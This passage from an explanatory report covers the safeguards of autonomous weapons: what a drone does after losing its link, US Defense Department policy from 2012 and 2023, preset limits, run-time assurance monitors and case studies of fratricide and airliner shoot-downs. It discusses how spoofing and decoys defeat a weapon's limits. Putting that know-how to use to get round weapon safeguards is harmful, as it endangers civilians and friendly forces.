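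A heartbeat, a signal the control station sends at regular intervals, makes veto mode safer because a drone that attacks only while heartbeats are arriving can distinguish an operator's silence from a broken command link. However, the heartbeat doesn't show that the drone's video is reaching the operator's screen. The drone would need separate confirmation of that, and neither signal would show whether the operator was watching.

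Once the drone has registered the loss, it can do one of five things:

| Behaviour | Main advantage | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Return | No attack, and the crew may recover the drone | May lead the enemy to the crew, or get lost if jamming also affects navigation |
| Loiter | The link may come back | Uses fuel and may be shot down |
| Self-destruct | Prevents a later attack and capture | Debris can injure people below, and the enemy can destroy the drone by jamming it |
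| Finish the selected attack | Carries out a human selection despite jamming | Nobody can respond to changes near the target |
| Go on selecting targets | The mission continues without communications | Nobody judges the objects it attacks |

The risk of finishing an attack after a drone loses its link to the operator depends largely on how long ago a person last saw the target. Suppose that civilians come near a parked lorry at random, once every five minutes on average. The chance that at least one arrives is about 3% during a 10-second loss of the link, but about 49% during a 200-second loss. It would be reasonable to let the drone finish in the first case and not in the second, even though the same operator selected the same lorry. The drone's response should therefore depend partly on the time since the operator's last clear view, rather than being the same for every lost link.

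Military planners have a serious objection to making every drone return when it loses its link, because an enemy can then protect a target with a jammer alone. The objection supports letting a drone finish an attack on a target that a person selected moments earlier, since jamming only at close range would then do little to protect it. It is a weaker argument for letting the drone select new targets. A failed mission is a loss, but if the target is a parked lorry, the crew can usually try again, and the jammer's transmissions may help them find and attack the jammer.

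Loitering seems the most cautious choice because it leaves the decision open, but the drone still has to switch to one of the other behaviours before its fuel runs out. The next section covers limits on time, area and targets that can make those behaviours safer.

### The American rule of 2012 and the 2023 text

The US Department of Defense once had an explicit rule for lost communications. Its 2012 directive, amended only administratively in 2017, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons aboard unmanned platforms to ensure that, with "degraded or lost communications", the weapons did not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not previously selected. This ruled out only the last of the five behaviours, so a drone could still finish an attack on a target its operator had already chosen.

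The 2012 directive let weapons that met its conditions go through ordinary approval, while others needed approval from three senior officials. On a natural reading, a drone that kept selecting targets after losing its link could therefore still enter service if those officials agreed. The directive's rule on lost links also did not cover weapons that were autonomous from the start. Its main effect was to prevent a drone from qualifying as semi-autonomous because it had a radio link and then becoming autonomous when the link failed.

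The 2023 version of the Department of Defense policy has no equivalent sentence. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes that version as the first major update since 2012, when Scharre led the group that drafted the original. The 2023 version mentions jamming and communications degradation only in its definition of "failure", among many other causes. It requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but this means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which is weaker than ruling out a particular behaviour.

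Other parts of the 2023 text have some of the same effect. A drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed has an *intended* autonomous mode, so it would need senior review. Under the rule for the scattered tanks, a weapon that can't stay within its commander's limits must stop or ask an operator. A drone in that position with no link can't ask, so it must stop. The 2012 version of this rule mentioned only time limits, and the 2023 version adds geographic area and other constraints.

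That leaves two gaps. The first is that a design flaw may cause a drone to select a new target after losing its link. Under the 2012 rule, a tester could have cut the link and failed the design if the drone attacked a new target. The 2023 text instead requires officials to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The second gap concerns autonomous weapons that have passed senior review. If the commander intended a drone to search a valley for an hour and it loses its link after five minutes, it may continue because it is still within the limits the commander intended. The 2012 rule would not have prevented this either.

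The 2023 version also made communications more important by widening an exemption from senior review. In 2012, the exemption covered supervised autonomous weapons that defended a crewed installation, or defended a crewed platform from on board. It now also covers *networked defence*, in which the weapon may be somewhere else, and the protection of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. An operator may have to supervise such a weapon over a link that an attacker can jam.

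The requirement that operators can stop a supervised weapon even when it has failed appears to address lost communications, since "failure" includes jamming. Taken literally, the requirement means that the weapon needs a second means of being stopped, such as a buried cable or a person stationed beside it. A gun that stops firing when its link fails would avoid unsupervised attacks, but an enemy could then jam it and attack the undefended base. A gun that keeps firing protects the base but has no supervisor when the exemption assumes one.

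The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the update that was due by early September and requires annual reviews of the directive. Restoring the 2012 sentence would give testers a clear standard again. The change would be modest, since it would still allow final guidance onto a selected target and would not prohibit autonomous weapons that had passed senior review.

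### When the operator loses contact with command

Lost communications can also remove oversight from a weapon that a person fully controls. In January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 soon after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. The unit's operator acted alone, and the official investigation described a failed link between the operator and command.

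By the definitions used for autonomous weapons, a human was in control in this case, because a person chose the target and decided to fire. The failed link mattered because it cut that person off from anyone who could correct the decision. Staff at a command post can compare reports from several radars and may know which airliners are leaving a nearby airport. An operator who can't reach them has to rely on one unit's information, perhaps with only seconds to decide.

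An air-defence unit needs a rule for what its crew, as well as its machines, should do when contact with headquarters is lost. If the crew must hold fire until headquarters answers, headquarters must approve each shot. If the crew may fire when nobody answers, headquarters has only a veto, which it loses when the radio fails. Holding fire may let a missile through, while firing without an answer may destroy an airliner, so the right rule depends on the same considerations as a machine's default action when it loses contact.

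Unlike a program, a frightened person may break a rule against firing without authorization from command. A launcher could be designed not to fire until it receives a code from command, but an enemy could then disable it by jamming the radio. Commanders could reduce that risk by adding a second, independent link. They could also give crews direct access to civilian flight information, so they can check a track when they can't reach command.

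## Limits set before launch and safe fallback states

A drone that loses its link keeps any limits its crew set before launch. A *preset limit* restricts where, when, what or how often a weapon may attack, and the weapon enforces it without an operator. A *fallback state* is what the weapon does when it reaches a limit, detects a fault or loses its link.

In *Bounded Autonomy*, a chapter on military AI, Schraagen argues that autonomous weapons work only within bounds people have set, and that these bounds make human control possible. How much control the bounds give depends on whether the weapon can detect that it has reached one.

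### What a weapon has to sense

| Limit | Example | What the weapon needs | Enforcement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 40 minutes from launch | A clock | Ends the search | Clock fault |
| Number of attacks | Two | A counter, or only two warheads | Locks the release | Counter fault |
| Area | A box 5 km by 5 km | Its own position and the target's | Turns back, rejects targets outside | False navigation signals |
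| Target type | Rocket launchers only | A sensor and recognition software | Rejects poor matches | Lookalikes and decoys |
| Civilian presence | Nobody within 50 metres | A camera that can detect people | Holds fire or breaks off | People indoors or under trees |

Limits on duration and number of attacks are the easiest to enforce because the weapon only needs a clock and a counter. A drone with one warhead can't attack twice, whatever its software does. But neither limit affects whether that one attack hits a missile launcher or a school bus. The limits that most directly affect who gets hurt are also the least reliable, because the software has to interpret its surroundings to apply them.

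Phalanx falls between these extremes. According to Schraagen, its operators set minimum and maximum values for a target's speed and angle of approach. Radar measures both well, but the gun will also destroy a friendly aircraft that meets the criteria. Raising the minimum speed would protect a returning helicopter, but it would also let a slow attack drone through.

A limit on civilian presence is especially hard to enforce because a drone's camera can miss people who are there. Suppose it detects 90% of people in the open and none indoors. If half the people near a target are indoors, the drone misses 55% of them. The crew can partly solve this by marking houses as no-attack areas before launch. The drone then only has to check positions against the crew's map, although the map may be out of date.

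An area limit has to cover the target as well as the drone. A drone just inside the permitted area may have a clear view of a lorry outside it, so the program must estimate the lorry's position before attacking.

### The rule that a weapon must stop or ask

The Department of Defense rule applied earlier to the scattered tanks covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon that can't stay within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The department also requires testing, training and procedures that give "sufficient confidence" that weapons will comply.

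The department sets no maximum for any limit. A commander who intends a drone to search everything within 50 km for two hours can comply, as can one who intends it to search a small area for ten minutes. "Other constraints" could include the number of attacks or the presence of civilians, but the department doesn't require a limit on either. Senior reviewers must separately verify that a weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets, again in line with what the commander and operator intend. If a later version of an approved weapon has a substantially different set of targets or operating environment, it may need a new senior review.

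The effect of "terminate" depends on the weapon. A drone can break off its dive, and a missile that can still steer might be able to turn towards empty ground. A gun can only stop firing, so it has to check its limits before each burst.

### How much a smaller search area helps

Suppose a drone is looking for a rocket launcher in a region with 0.2 civilian vehicles per square kilometre that resemble one. Its seeker wrongly accepts 2% of these lookalikes. The expected number of wrong acceptances is

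density × area × rate of wrong acceptance

A box of 25 square kilometres contains 5 lookalikes on average, and the drone would wrongly accept an average of 0.1 of them. A circle with a radius of 50 km covers about 7,854 square kilometres, 314 times the area of the box, and contains about 1,571 lookalikes. With the same seeker accuracy, the drone would wrongly accept about 31 of these if it examined them all.

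A drone with one warhead can't make 31 wrong attacks, because it dives on the first vehicle it accepts. Suppose the area also contains one real launcher, which the seeker always recognises, and the drone comes across vehicles in random order. It then hits the launcher about 95% of the time in the small box, but only about 3% of the time in the large circle. Having a single warhead limits the damage from searching a large area, but the drone will almost certainly hit the wrong vehicle.

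The calculation treats the region as a photograph. Changing some assumptions for the small box gives very different results:

| Change | Expected wrong acceptances |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| The search lasts two hours and each vehicle stays ten minutes on average | 1.3 |
| Density rises to 4 lookalikes per square kilometre | 2 |
| The seeker examines each vehicle ten times, with independent errors | 0.9 |

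Traffic makes a duration limit much more important. There are still about 5 lookalikes in the box at any moment, but about 65 pass through it in two hours. A ten-minute search would encounter about 10. Density can also change between planning and launch, for instance if people start fleeing a town along a road that crosses the box.

Examining a vehicle repeatedly raises the risk because the seeker may correctly reject it nine times and still accept it as a target on the tenth. The size of the increase depends on why the seeker makes mistakes. If glare or an unlucky angle causes them, each new look could produce an error. If the vehicle's shape causes them, the result may be the same every time.

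Errors caused by shape also tend to cluster. Suppose the seeker always accepts one model of flatbed lorry and makes no other mistakes. If that model makes up 2% of lookalikes, the average is unchanged. Most boxes will contain none of these lorries, but a box that includes a haulage company's depot might contain 20, and the seeker will accept them all. Sending ten drones with the same software gives no protection, because they will all make the same mistake. A limit of two attacks for the whole group would help, but the drones would need a working link to keep a joint count. Without one, each drone needs its own limit, and ten drones with one warhead each could still destroy ten lorries.

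The 2% error rate would come from tests, and wartime conditions may differ. Schraagen cites fellow contributor Lindsay's argument that AI depends on large-scale data and stable judgments, which war tends to destroy. Crews camouflage vehicles, weld on armour and drive them damaged. If these changes raised the error rate from 2% to 20%, the expected number of wrong acceptances would rise tenfold, just as it would if the box were ten times larger.

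### How a simple monitor can control a complicated program

A drone inside its permitted area may be flying too fast to avoid leaving it, so enforcing an area limit requires checking more than the drone's position. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but the driver can't prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the *constraint set*, which contains every state that currently breaks no limit, from the smaller *safe set*, which contains the states from which the system can keep obeying its limits.

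For an aircraft in a level turn, the difference depends on its turning radius:

radius = speed² ÷ (*g* × tangent of the bank angle)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second every second. A drone flying straight at the edge of its box at 50 metres a second, and banking at 45 degrees to turn, needs about 255 metres to avoid crossing it. If the drone takes a second to start turning, it needs another 50 metres. A jet at 200 metres a second needs about 4 km at the same bank angle, even if it starts turning instantly. Both aircraft must therefore react well before they reach the boundary their commander set.

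*Run-time assurance* is a way to make it do so. A *primary controller*, which may be a person or a complicated program, proposes each command. A simpler monitor then decides whether to let the command through:

1. It measures the system's current state, such as position, speed and direction.
2. It checks whether a prepared backup manoeuvre could still keep the system within its limits. Some monitors do this by simulating the manoeuvre, and others use a safe set that engineers calculated beforehand.
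3. If there is enough margin, it passes the proposed command on unchanged.
4. If the margin has almost gone, it replaces or modifies the command.

Engineers then have to verify the monitor and the backup manoeuvre, but they don't have to prove that the primary controller will always stay within the limits. This is useful when the primary controller is a neural network that nobody can fully verify, or software that changes often. Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the primary controller. The guarantee also covers only a mathematical model of the system, so it doesn't hold if the real system behaves very differently.

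### When the machine overrides the pilot

The US Air Force uses this idea to stop its pilots from flying into the ground. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts when an aircraft is about to hit the terrain, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force began installing it in F-16s in September 2014.

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, according to Hobbs and colleagues. An instructor in another aircraft radioed "two recover" at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At the jet's average rate of descent, about four seconds passed between the first call and the third. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over as the instructor made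 the third call, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The instructor understood the danger and had the authority and a working radio to give the order, but the only person who could carry it out was unconscious. Auto GCAS could act directly on the aircraft's controls.

Counts of the aircraft and pilots saved by the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System vary. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. The totals may date from different times. Each save also assumes that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious but less certain when a disoriented pilot might have recovered.

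The laboratory, which helped develop the system, also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. By the laboratory's count, these make up 75% of all F-16 deaths, so the system could prevent roughly 74% of the total. The share of such deaths it has actually prevented may differ from 98%.

Air Combat Command, which equips and trains much of the Air Force's fighter fleet, says Auto GCAS should activate only when necessary. A system that often pulled up during safe low flying would interfere with missions and give pilots a reason to switch it off. Pilots can also override it, according to Defence Blog, so they keep final control while conscious, and the system can still recover the aircraft if they pass out.

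Avoiding collisions with the ground suits automation unusually well because pilots almost never intend to fly into the ground, the ground doesn't move, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. A limit such as "attack only rocket launchers" has none of these advantages.

### A jet that shares control

Auto GCAS takes the controls completely for a moment. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can fly under the control of a person or an AI program. Their software, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre:

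actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight of the backup command, λ, depends on the remaining margin, *h*, which the software measures by simulating the backup manoeuvre. While *h* is positive, λ = e^(−β*h*), where engineers choose β to set how early the software intervenes. The backup command has a weight of 5% when β*h* is 3, 37% when β*h* is 1, and 100% when no margin is left. The backup manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which can keep the jet inside a boundary on the map and away from altitude limits.

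In September 2024, a human pilot flew 14 tests of this system in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. For one test, the researchers set an artificial floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700, and the pilot tried to fly through both. Guardrails kept the aircraft between them while leaving the pilot partly in control.

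Singletary and colleagues report complete success, but their g-force test shows how engineers can define success loosely. They limited the load to between 0.2 and 4 g by restricting the commands that could reach the aircraft. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured load briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responded with a delay. Such a small overshoot hardly matters for a pilot's comfort, but it could be serious for a weapon if there is a hospital on the other side of the boundary, so the crew would need to set the software's boundary further back.

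The model behind the tests also ignored wind and treated the aircraft as a single point. The flights are good evidence that the method can work on a real jet despite these simplifications, but 14 tests are too few to reveal rare failures. A human flew every test, so the results show that software can restrain a pilot who is being deliberately difficult, but not how well it handles an AI pilot's mistakes.

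These results are most relevant to limits on area. Before the jet tests, researchers used the same method to stop a quadcopter flying at more than 100 km/h before it crossed a virtual boundary. There is less evidence for other parts of a mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier monitors focused on collisions, staying on the road and similar dangers to the vehicle. It instead examines whether a command would still let the vehicle avoid restricted regions and finish within its remaining budget. Even a monitor that does this well doesn't determine whether a vehicle filmed by a drone is a rocket launcher.

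A weapon's monitor could also block a human operator's orders, such as an order to attack outside the approved area. This would stop an attack caused by a misplaced cursor, but it would also stop an attack on a real launcher 200 metres outside the area, so commanders would probably want a way to override the monitor. Requiring a second person to approve each override would preserve much of the protection, as long as someone were available and had time to check.

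### When doing nothing is dangerous

The backup manoeuvre has to end somewhere safe. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a ground vehicle can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle and a spacecraft can enter a suitable orbit. In their spacecraft example, the orbit uses no fuel, so the craft could stay there indefinitely. A circling drone needs a reserve of fuel or battery charge to reach a landing site, and the monitor has to treat the loss of that reserve as another boundary. Before launching a munition that can't land, the crew should choose a place for it to crash.

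Holding fire is usually a safe fallback for a loitering munition, whose crew can often attack later. For a ship under missile attack, ending the engagement can lead to deaths just as continuing it can, and asking an operator may use up the few seconds left to respond.

The best fallback for the ship depends on what has failed. If the gun's tracking radar stops working, the gun probably can't hit the missile, so holding fire gives up little protection and the crew should use another weapon. If the gun loses information about friendly aircraft but can still track accurately, its program could keep firing, but only at very fast tracks coming straight at the ship. In a peaceful harbour, the gun should hold fire after the same fault. The crew therefore has to choose the fallback along with the mode, and risks the same confusion if it changes one and forgets the other.

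Designers also have to decide when a fallback ends. A *latched* system stays in its fallback until it meets a set condition, while an *unlatched* one resumes normal operation as soon as it is back in the safe set. An unlatched system suits a pilot who has recovered from a dive and needs the controls back quickly. But if a navigation fault took a drone out of its permitted area, the drone shouldn't resume its search just because its position appears correct. Requiring an operator's approval is safer, even if the link is lost and approval never comes.

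### Limits that fail without warning

A weapon can exceed its limits without detecting it if its measurements are wrong. In *spoofing*, an enemy transmits false navigation signals so that a receiver calculates the wrong position. If the signals shift a drone's calculated position 3 km to the west, the drone will search a box 3 km east of the intended one. If the box is 5 km wide, 60% of the area it searches will be outside the limit. A monitor that uses the same position won't detect the error, so the weapon won't stop or request human input.

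The monitor can compare the satellite position with an independent estimate, perhaps from motion sensors or pictures of the terrain. A sudden jump of 3 km would be obvious. A gradual shift is harder to detect because motion sensors also drift. If the monitor tolerates a disagreement that grows by 1 metre a second, a spoofer could build up a 3 km error in 50 minutes. A ten-minute limit on the flight would keep the error to 600 metres, provided the clock didn't depend on the same satellites.

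Detecting the deception doesn't settle which fallback to use. A drone that has lost track of its position may be unable to return home or find the empty field its crew chose for a crash. It needs either a second means of navigation or a fallback that doesn't depend on knowing its position.

Misclassification causes the same kind of silent failure. If recognition software labels a bus a rocket launcher, a monitor that relies on that label will approve the target. Requiring a match from a second sensor with its own software could help. If each sensor wrongly accepted 2% of lookalikes independently, both would accept only 0.04%, and the expected number of wrong acceptances in the 50 km circle would fall from 31 to about 0.6. But if each recognises 90% of real launchers, both will recognise only 81%. The benefit shrinks if the same features, such as a long metal frame on the back of a lorry,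 mislead both sensors.

The Department of Defense includes spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure and requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt. Testers would need to include attacks on the limits themselves, because an enemy who learns the limits can exploit them. For example, if a drone must hold fire when civilians are present, a few heated mannequins beside a launcher might be enough to stop it from attacking. The crew could relax that limit, but the drone would then be more likely to attack when real civilians were beside the launcher.

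## What operators did in real engagements

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado bomber descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had misidentified the Tornado because its flight matched a preset profile for a radar-hunting missile. The battery's operators saw the misidentified aircraft as a symbol on a screen and had about a minute to catch the error.

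Official inquiries into this shoot-down and a few others establish what the machine indicated, how people interpreted it and how much time they had. These inquiries are the best evidence about intervention in combat, although each was held because something went wrong.

### A Tornado that fitted the profile of a missile

The Patriot computer recognised hostile missiles partly by their flight path and their failure to answer *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a system that sends an aircraft a coded query and waits for its reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

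The crew's radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it and got no answer because its IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. A second, unencrypted query might have identified the aircraft, but nobody had loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture. The ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters, not that its missiles fired themselves.

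The crew had a minute, much longer than the ten seconds or less that ARI gives for the same event. They used it to query the track and fire. According to the ministry, the crew launched the missile, so this looks like an approval rather than a missed veto. A US Central Command report cited by FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained and says they fired at 25 km. The British inquiry considered them fully trained but criticised their training for teaching them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

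The inquiry listed eight contributory factors and found that the crew had obeyed the rules of engagement. It also found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, had the crew waited. They had time to intervene but had been trained not to use it. Given what they knew, waiting would have been risky, since a real missile would have destroyed their radar and perhaps killed them.

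### The second Patriot shoot-down

Eleven days later, a Patriot killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot. He was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk in an F/A-18 (The Register, 2004). The system had again misclassified an aircraft as a missile, this time as a ballistic missile.

Accounts differ on what the operators did. The AI Incident Database, which reproduces The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), describes the event in its title as a misclassification followed by approval to fire. Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes an order to bring the launchers to "ready" while the system was set to fire automatically, so the missiles launched without a separate order to shoot. If Scharre is right, the officers caused the launch while thinking they were only preparing to decide whether to fire. In that case, they confused the system's modes, as airline pilots also do, and a longer review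 time would not have helped because nobody knew that the review had ended.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, studied Patriot's performance in the war and reported in 2005 that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. The board recommended involving operators more and changing the software, displays and training to support this.

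### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iran Air Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing 290 people. The crew had misjudged the aircraft, although the ship's Aegis system had tracked it correctly. Aegis showed a single aircraft that climbed steadily and gave only the type of IFF reply that airliners give, according to Fogarty (1988), *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, the report of the admiral who led the US inquiry.

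The misidentification began at a separate IFF console. Its operator had aimed the query at the area around the airfield, and the aim stayed there as the aircraft flew away. The console briefly showed a code, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator announced a possible F-14, and another sailor attached that label to the track on the large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched. Those screens could not show altitude in real time, so an officer had to read the small display at his own console to find out whether the aircraft was climbing.

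In the last few minutes, several of the crew came to believe that the aircraft was diving at them. The ship's data tapes show how far memory and measurement parted. One nautical mile is 1.85 km, and the recollections come from two operators:

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude an operator recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft |
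| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 ft | 7,800 ft |

Just over seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. The captain, William Rogers, was directing a gun battle with Iranian speedboats when he learned of a possible air threat, about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided. General Crist, the head of US Central Command, reviewed Fogarty's findings and concluded that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

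Rogers's air-defence officer asked to engage at 20 nautical miles, but Rogers held off because the ship had detected no electronic emissions that matched a fighter. Waiting until 10 nautical miles gained about a minute and a half at the airliner's speed, but the crew did not use that time to check their information. The air-defence officer passed on shouted reports that the aircraft was descending without looking at the display in front of him, which showed it climbing. Another officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, then fired two missiles.

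The crew had also broadcast warnings, and took the lack of an answer as a sign of hostility. In *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history of the event, Cox (2018) counts seven warnings on the military distress frequency and three on the international one. The airliner had no equipment to receive the military frequency, according to a UPI (1988) report on an investigation by the UN's civil aviation agency. Some warnings were addressed to an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot would probably not have realized they were meant for him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Warning to Iran Jet Came Seconds Before Attack, Report Says*, the same investigation found only one warning coded specifically for flight 655, which another ship sent about 40 seconds before the missiles hit.

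Investigators could not fully explain the imagined descent. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress who expects an attack rejects information that doesn't fit. Cox attributes the error to a change in track numbers. The system had changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to a US Navy jet far away, which was descending towards a carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, the answer he got was accurate but described the jet. Fogarty's timeline supports part of this: about two minutes before the launch, a console operator called up 4474 for five seconds, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away doing 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner doing 445, while the tapes had it at about 380. The mix-up explains the wrong speed well, but it doesn't fully explain the reported descent, because people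 kept reporting one while their own consoles showed the airliner climbing.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and Captain Rogers had other reasons for suspicion. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used, that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis data alone.

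That last finding doesn't justify leaving such decisions to the machine. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify a type of aircraft. Its data would have shown Rogers that an unidentified aircraft was climbing towards him, and a program set to fire at unidentified aircraft inside 10 nautical miles would have killed the same people. The finding is a much better argument for putting altitude on the big screen, which Crowe recommended looking into.

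### Gettysburg

Thirty-six years later, another Aegis cruiser made a similar mistake, shooting down a US Navy F/A-18 while its own equipment was working much less well. On 22 December 2024, F/A-18s were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea after strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. The cruiser Gettysburg, which ran the group's air defence, had two of them tagged as "unknown" instead of friendly, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, and IFF had been failing on and off for weeks. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the engagements so that its helicopter could land, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

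The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were returning, and that the new team did not know about the IFF fault. An operator who believes IFF is working will treat a missing reply as a warning, though it means nothing if the system is broken. The team also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. Even so, investigators found "multiple data points" that should have marked the jets as friendly.

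The captain of a Navy cruiser mistook two fighter jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired one missile at each within about a minute. The first crew ejected just before the hit. The second crew watched a missile pass one or two plane lengths behind them. The cruiser tracked a third jet but did not fire. People across the strike group had time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

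Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain on duty gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and The War Zone reports that other calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard.

Investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said the admiral should have stopped the second shot. They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists as causes too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for juniors speaking up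 when a senior is about to make a mistake. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. The IFF software problem also affected other ships, and the Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

The Navy excused Rogers, whose system worked, and condemned the Gettysburg's captain, whose system didn't, because the two inquiries applied different tests. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information he used. The later investigation judged the Gettysburg's captain by the "totality of information" available to him. Under that stricter test, Rogers would also have been judged on the altitude shown on a dozen consoles around him. The choice of test matters for any supervised weapon, because an operator judged only by the information that reached him has little reason to look for more.

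### Two helicopters and no autonomous weapon

People also make these mistakes without an automated recommendation. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq for Operation Provide Comfort shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing 26 people.

The fighters' radars had found two slow, low contacts. Electronic queries produced no lasting friendly reply, partly because the helicopters were using the wrong code for that area. The pilots then flew past to look, as advocates of human control would want. The lead pilot identified the helicopters as Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet design. They were Army Black Hawks, whose external fuel tanks made them look somewhat like Hinds. The second pilot did not clearly confirm or dispute the identification. The fighters fired their missiles about eight minutes after the first radar contact. The crew of an AWACS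 radar aircraft, whose job included controlling the fighters, had known that friendly helicopters were in the area but did not warn the pilots. The Air Force's accident board blamed a chain of failures, including the pilots' misidentification, the AWACS crew's failure to warn them, and a task force that had never properly included the Army's helicopters in its airspace plans.

Many of these problems recur in the Patriot and Aegis cases. IFF fails or misleads, units that share the sky have not trained together, and somebody who knows better stays quiet. Cox writes that in 1988 the captain of the frigate Sides judged flight 655 to be an airliner, but assumed that the Vincennes had better information and kept his assessment to himself. *Apache Helicopter Fratricide Incident*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, covers a case from February 1991 in which a helicopter crew destroyed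 two American armoured vehicles without the involvement of automation, killing two soldiers. It would therefore be wrong to blame automation alone for the Tornado or Gettysburg disaster.

Automation changed where the first error came from and how far it could spread. The F-15 pilot's misjudgment was his own and affected two helicopters. The Patriot criteria were a computer setting, so other batteries with the same setting could have misread the next Tornado in the same way. The cases do not support a general rule to trust the machine more or less. The Vincennes crew should have believed their radar's altitude reading, since radar measures altitude well. But the Patriot computer's "anti-radiation missile" classification was a guess from loose criteria, and its crew should have doubted it. The displays did little to help operators tell measurements from guesses.

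### Twenty seconds a target

In all these engagements, the people involved believed they were about to be attacked or were looking at the target themselves. Reports from Gaza describe approval under very different conditions.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, on a program called Lavender that the Israeli army used to mark people as suspected militants. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, and said he added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. The sources also said an internal check of several hundred cases had found that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time.

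Habsora, a decision-support system, proposes buildings rather than people as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that it had produced 100 targets a day, whereas analysts used to produce about 50 a year, and that the army had attacked about half of Habsora's targets. The army might not have attacked the rest because reviewers rejected them, or because it had too few aircraft.

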